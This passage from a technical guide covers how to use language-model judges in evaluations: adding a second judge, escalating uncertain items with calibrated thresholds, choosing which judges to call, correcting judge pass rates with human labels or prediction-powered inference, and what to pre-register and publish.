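| Two judges, averaged | 20,000 | $200 | Disagreement on any item | A weaker judge distorts every score |
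| Second judge on the least certain 20% | 12,000 | $120 | Possible errors on doubtful items | Confident errors go unchecked |

Sending the least certain 20% to people instead would cost $8,000. Averaging costs much less, but it helps only if the judges are about equally accurate and their errors don't overlap too much.

The cheapest useful addition to a single judge is a second judge that grades a random 10% of the items. With 10,000 items, grading 1,000 of them costs $10, while grading all of them costs $100. Suppose each judge's scores have a standard deviation of one point and the two judges' scores correlate at 0.6. The differences between their scores then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.4) = 0.89 points. With 1,000 items, the average difference has a 95% margin of 0.06 points, and an ICC(C,1) of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.64. Grading all 10,000 items would reduce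 the margin for the average difference to 0.02 points, but few teams need that much precision. For another $10, the primary judge can grade the same 1,000 items again, which shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

A random 10% sample is too small for comparing systems whose scores are close. If the 10,000 items come from ten systems, the sample contains only about 100 items from each. The difference between two systems' gaps has a margin of 0.25 points, so the sample can't show whether a system that leads by 0.1 points would still lead under a different judge. Having the second judge grade every item from the two leading systems would cost $20 and reduce the margin to 0.08.

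### Sending uncertain items to another judge

A team that escalates uncertain items has to choose a threshold for uncertainty. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to set that threshold for judges that pick the better of two answers.

1. People label about 500 pairs of answers from the same source as the pairs awaiting judgment.
2. The judge picks a winner for each pair, along with a confidence score. In the main version, five prompts each show the model a different set of example choices by human annotators. The confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the winner.
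3. The team chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people. It starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people above it. From this count, it calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. The team lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds 15%.
5. Pairs below the threshold go to a stronger judge. The team sets that judge's threshold in the same way, using the labelled pairs that the first judge left undecided. Pairs on which no judge is confident get no verdict.

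For example, suppose a single judge's confidence is above the threshold on 300 labelled pairs, and the judge disagrees with people on 36 of them (12%). The 90% upper limit is 14.8%, so the threshold passes. With 37 disagreements, the limit would be 15.1% and the threshold would fail.

Jung and colleagues tested the method with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On Chatbot Arena conversations, with a target of 85%, the method gave verdicts on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. When they instead used the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the labelled sample, with no allowance for chance, GPT-4 met the target on new pairs only 54.4% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) makes the same objection to thresholds set by hand or tuned on a validation set.

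With five prompts per judge, the process cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair, but with one prompt per judge it cost about a third less. The one-prompt version still gave verdicts on 60.9% of pairs, so the extra prompts added little.

The guarantee covers average agreement with people across all accepted pairs. A judge could meet an 85% target while agreeing with people on 95% of pairs involving one system and 70% of those involving another. People also agreed with each other less often on the pairs without a verdict (81.5%) than on the accepted pairs (90.2%). A win rate calculated only from accepted pairs therefore describes the clearer cases, and people need to grade at least a random sample of the pairs without a verdict.

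The labelled pairs also have to resemble the new ones. When Jung and colleagues used different systems' answers for the labelled and new pairs, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but both sets came from Chatbot Arena. The method only covers comparisons between two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to more than two options, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies them to factual correctness.

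### Choosing which judges to call

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) gives a procedure for using labels to find out which of several candidate judges are worth paying for.

1. People label a few hundred items, and every candidate judge grades them.
2. The team divides the items into groups that it can recognise before calling a judge, such as types of question.
3. On a quarter of the items, the team calculates how often an answer is good for each pattern of verdicts. It then measures the squared error of those predictions on another quarter.
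4. The team adds the judge that reduces this error most and repeats the search. It stops when no remaining judge reduces the error by more than a set amount, which was 0.005 in the main tests.
5. The team repeats the search within each group to find judges worth calling only there.
6. It tests the finished plan on the other half of the items.

The table shows accuracy against the reference labels, averaged over ten random splits.

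| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Selected judges per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs designed to test judges (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.46 |
| Validity of mathematical reasoning (GSM8K) | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.90 |
| Safety of replies (JailbreakBench) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.29 |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.70 |
| Preferences (RewardBench) | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.80 |
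| Public votes (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.00 |

The procedure stopped after one judge on the public votes and on a set of rated summaries. On programming problems with reliable automatic tests, it stopped after the tests and called no model. On MATH-500, calling every judge was more accurate than the selected plan.

Most of the gain on LLMBar probably came from finding two judges that complement each other, although Zhu and colleagues attribute it to sending different groups of items to different judges. In their results, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Prometheus 2 were in the main plan in all ten splits. With a stricter stopping rule, the plan used an average of exactly two judges per item, and accuracy rose to 74.4%.

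The procedure protects against redundant judges. When the team added four exact copies of one judge to the candidates, the plan didn't change. A jury that weighted all the judges by estimated reliability got worse, because the copies had too much influence.

The plans were unstable. Halving the number of labels for LLMBar barely changed accuracy, but of all the calls in the two plans, only about a quarter appeared in both. The stopping rule also gives no guarantee about other items or other combinations of judges. In three of the ten safety splits, no single judge could reduce the error enough, but two together would have. Most of the candidate judges were small open-weight models, and a second judge may add less to a stronger one.

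### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

Human labels show how often a judge passes good answers (its sensitivity) and fails bad ones (its specificity). If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will pass

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

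Suppose a judge passes 54% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them, passing 80 and failing 120. The judge passes 72 of the 80 good answers, so its sensitivity is 0.90, and fails 84 of the 120 bad ones, so its specificity is 0.70. The corrected pass rate is (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.24/0.60, or 40%, which is 14 percentage points lower than the judge's pass rate.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. Let n be the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled answers that people passed and failed. Writing q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

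[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 54% | ±1.0 |
| 200 human labels alone | 40% | ±6.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 40% | ±9.4 |
| Weighted combination of labels and judge | 40% | ±5.5 |

The formula does worse here than ignoring the judge and using the 200 labels directly. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does better. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85, and the true rate can't be too close to 0 or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

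They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge in that example has the same error rates as here but passes 30% of answers, which is the share it would pass if every answer were bad. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. For the 54% example, the formula would need nearly 800 labels.

The last row of the table uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts:

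θ = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts the labels and is about 0.57 here. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the simpler version with λ = 1 is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula. In the example, you would need about 300 human labels to match the precision of the weighted combination without the judge, so the judge's verdicts replace about 100 labels, or $400. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many labels a study needs.

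The formula's advantage is that the labels can come from an older batch. If this month's answers are better than last month's, last month's human pass rate is out of date, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity may not have changed. Lee and colleagues point out that the same approach works for several grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve another.

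Using one system's error rates to correct another system's pass rate is riskier. Suppose another system also has a true pass rate of 40%, but the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.80. The judge passes 48% of them. Applying the formula with the first system's error rates gives (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60, or 30%, so the two systems appear ten percentage points apart even though their true pass rates are the same.

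*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found larger differences in practice. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for different systems could make the better system look clearly worse, so a team comparing systems should label some answers from each.

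### Human labels or a second judge?

Having a second judge grade all 10,000 answers would cost $100, compared with $800 for the 200 labels. Suppose the second judge passes 46% of the answers and the first passes 54%. The team would know that at least one judge is off by four points or more, but not which one, and the average of 50% would still be ten points above the true rate of 40%. The labels are clearly worth the extra $700 if the team needs an absolute pass rate. If it needs to rank ten systems, the second judge may be the better first purchase, because 200 labels would provide only 20 per system.

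Once a team has labels, a second judge can make the estimate slightly more precise. In the example, the judge's verdicts correlate at 0.59 with the human labels. If combining two judges raised that to 0.67, the margin of error would fall from 5.5 to 5.1 points, about as much as it would with 35 more labels. Those labels would cost $140, so the second judge would just about pay for itself.

Other judges can also help choose which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge agrees with people, using statistics such as the ICC. Its method draws 20 random sets of items and measures the judge's agreement with other models on each. People then label the set on which this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. On average, the method reduced the estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random sample and needed 32.5% fewer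 labels for the same accuracy. It doesn't aim for an unbiased estimate, so the margins in the table above would not apply to a sample chosen this way.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a team labels more of the items the judge is uncertain about and corrects for the uneven sampling.

The way people give their labels can change which judge looks best. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared asking raters for a single answer with letting them mark every answer they found reasonable. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when raters had to choose one answer. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude performed 30% worse. Teams should therefore give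 raters a rule for borderline cases or let them mark more than one answer.

### What to decide before scoring and what to publish

A team can avoid most later arguments by writing down a few decisions before it sees any scores:

- the primary judge, whose scores decide the main result
- the quantity on which the judges should agree, and the form of the ICC if the team uses one
- the rule for disagreements, such as averaging, a third judge or human review
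- how it will choose the items for the second judge and for people
- what would disqualify a judge, such as failing to return a readable grade for more than 2% of items.

The last rule can matter a lot. In one test, Zhu and colleagues lost 158 of 838 items to unreadable grades, nearly all from one version of a prompt. If the lost items were unusual, results from the rest would be misleading.

The published results should include:

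- each judge's average and standard deviation
- agreement on each criterion, with confidence intervals
- the main results under each judge separately, as CoMPASS reported them
- the number of missing grades and human labels, and how the team chose the items for labelling
- the full prompts and settings, the dates of the runs and the exact model versions, since a name such as "GPT-5.4" may not identify one fixed model.

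Releasing every judge's score for every item lets readers calculate any other statistic they need.

### When agreement comes out low

If the judges disagree because of a mistake, such as a reversed scale or misread grades, the team should correct it for both judges. If they disagree because one grades more harshly, a study that only ranks systems can go ahead as planned. If the cause is noise, more runs will help.

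If the judges apply different standards, people should grade a random sample that includes both disputed and agreed items. The team can then use separate practice items to rewrite the rubric and have both judges regrade everything with the new version. If the team reports agreement before and after the change, readers can see that the rubric changed because of the first result. A team without human labels can limit its claims to those that hold under both judges.

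Dropping the less favourable judge after seeing the results biases the reported improvement. Suppose a new system is no better than the old one, and two judges each estimate the difference with a standard error of one point. If the two estimates correlate at 0.4, a team that always keeps the more favourable one will report an average improvement of √(0.6/π) ≈ 0.44 points. Its chance of finding a false significant improvement rises from 2.5% with one judge to about 4.7%.

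Dropping a judge because it disagrees causes a similar problem, even if the team ignores which system wins. With three judges, removing the one that agrees least with the others always raises the average agreement, but that judge may be the only one that avoids a mistake the other two share. A team may still find a good, unforeseen reason to exclude a judge, such as a faulty prompt. It should explain the reason and publish the results with and without that judge.
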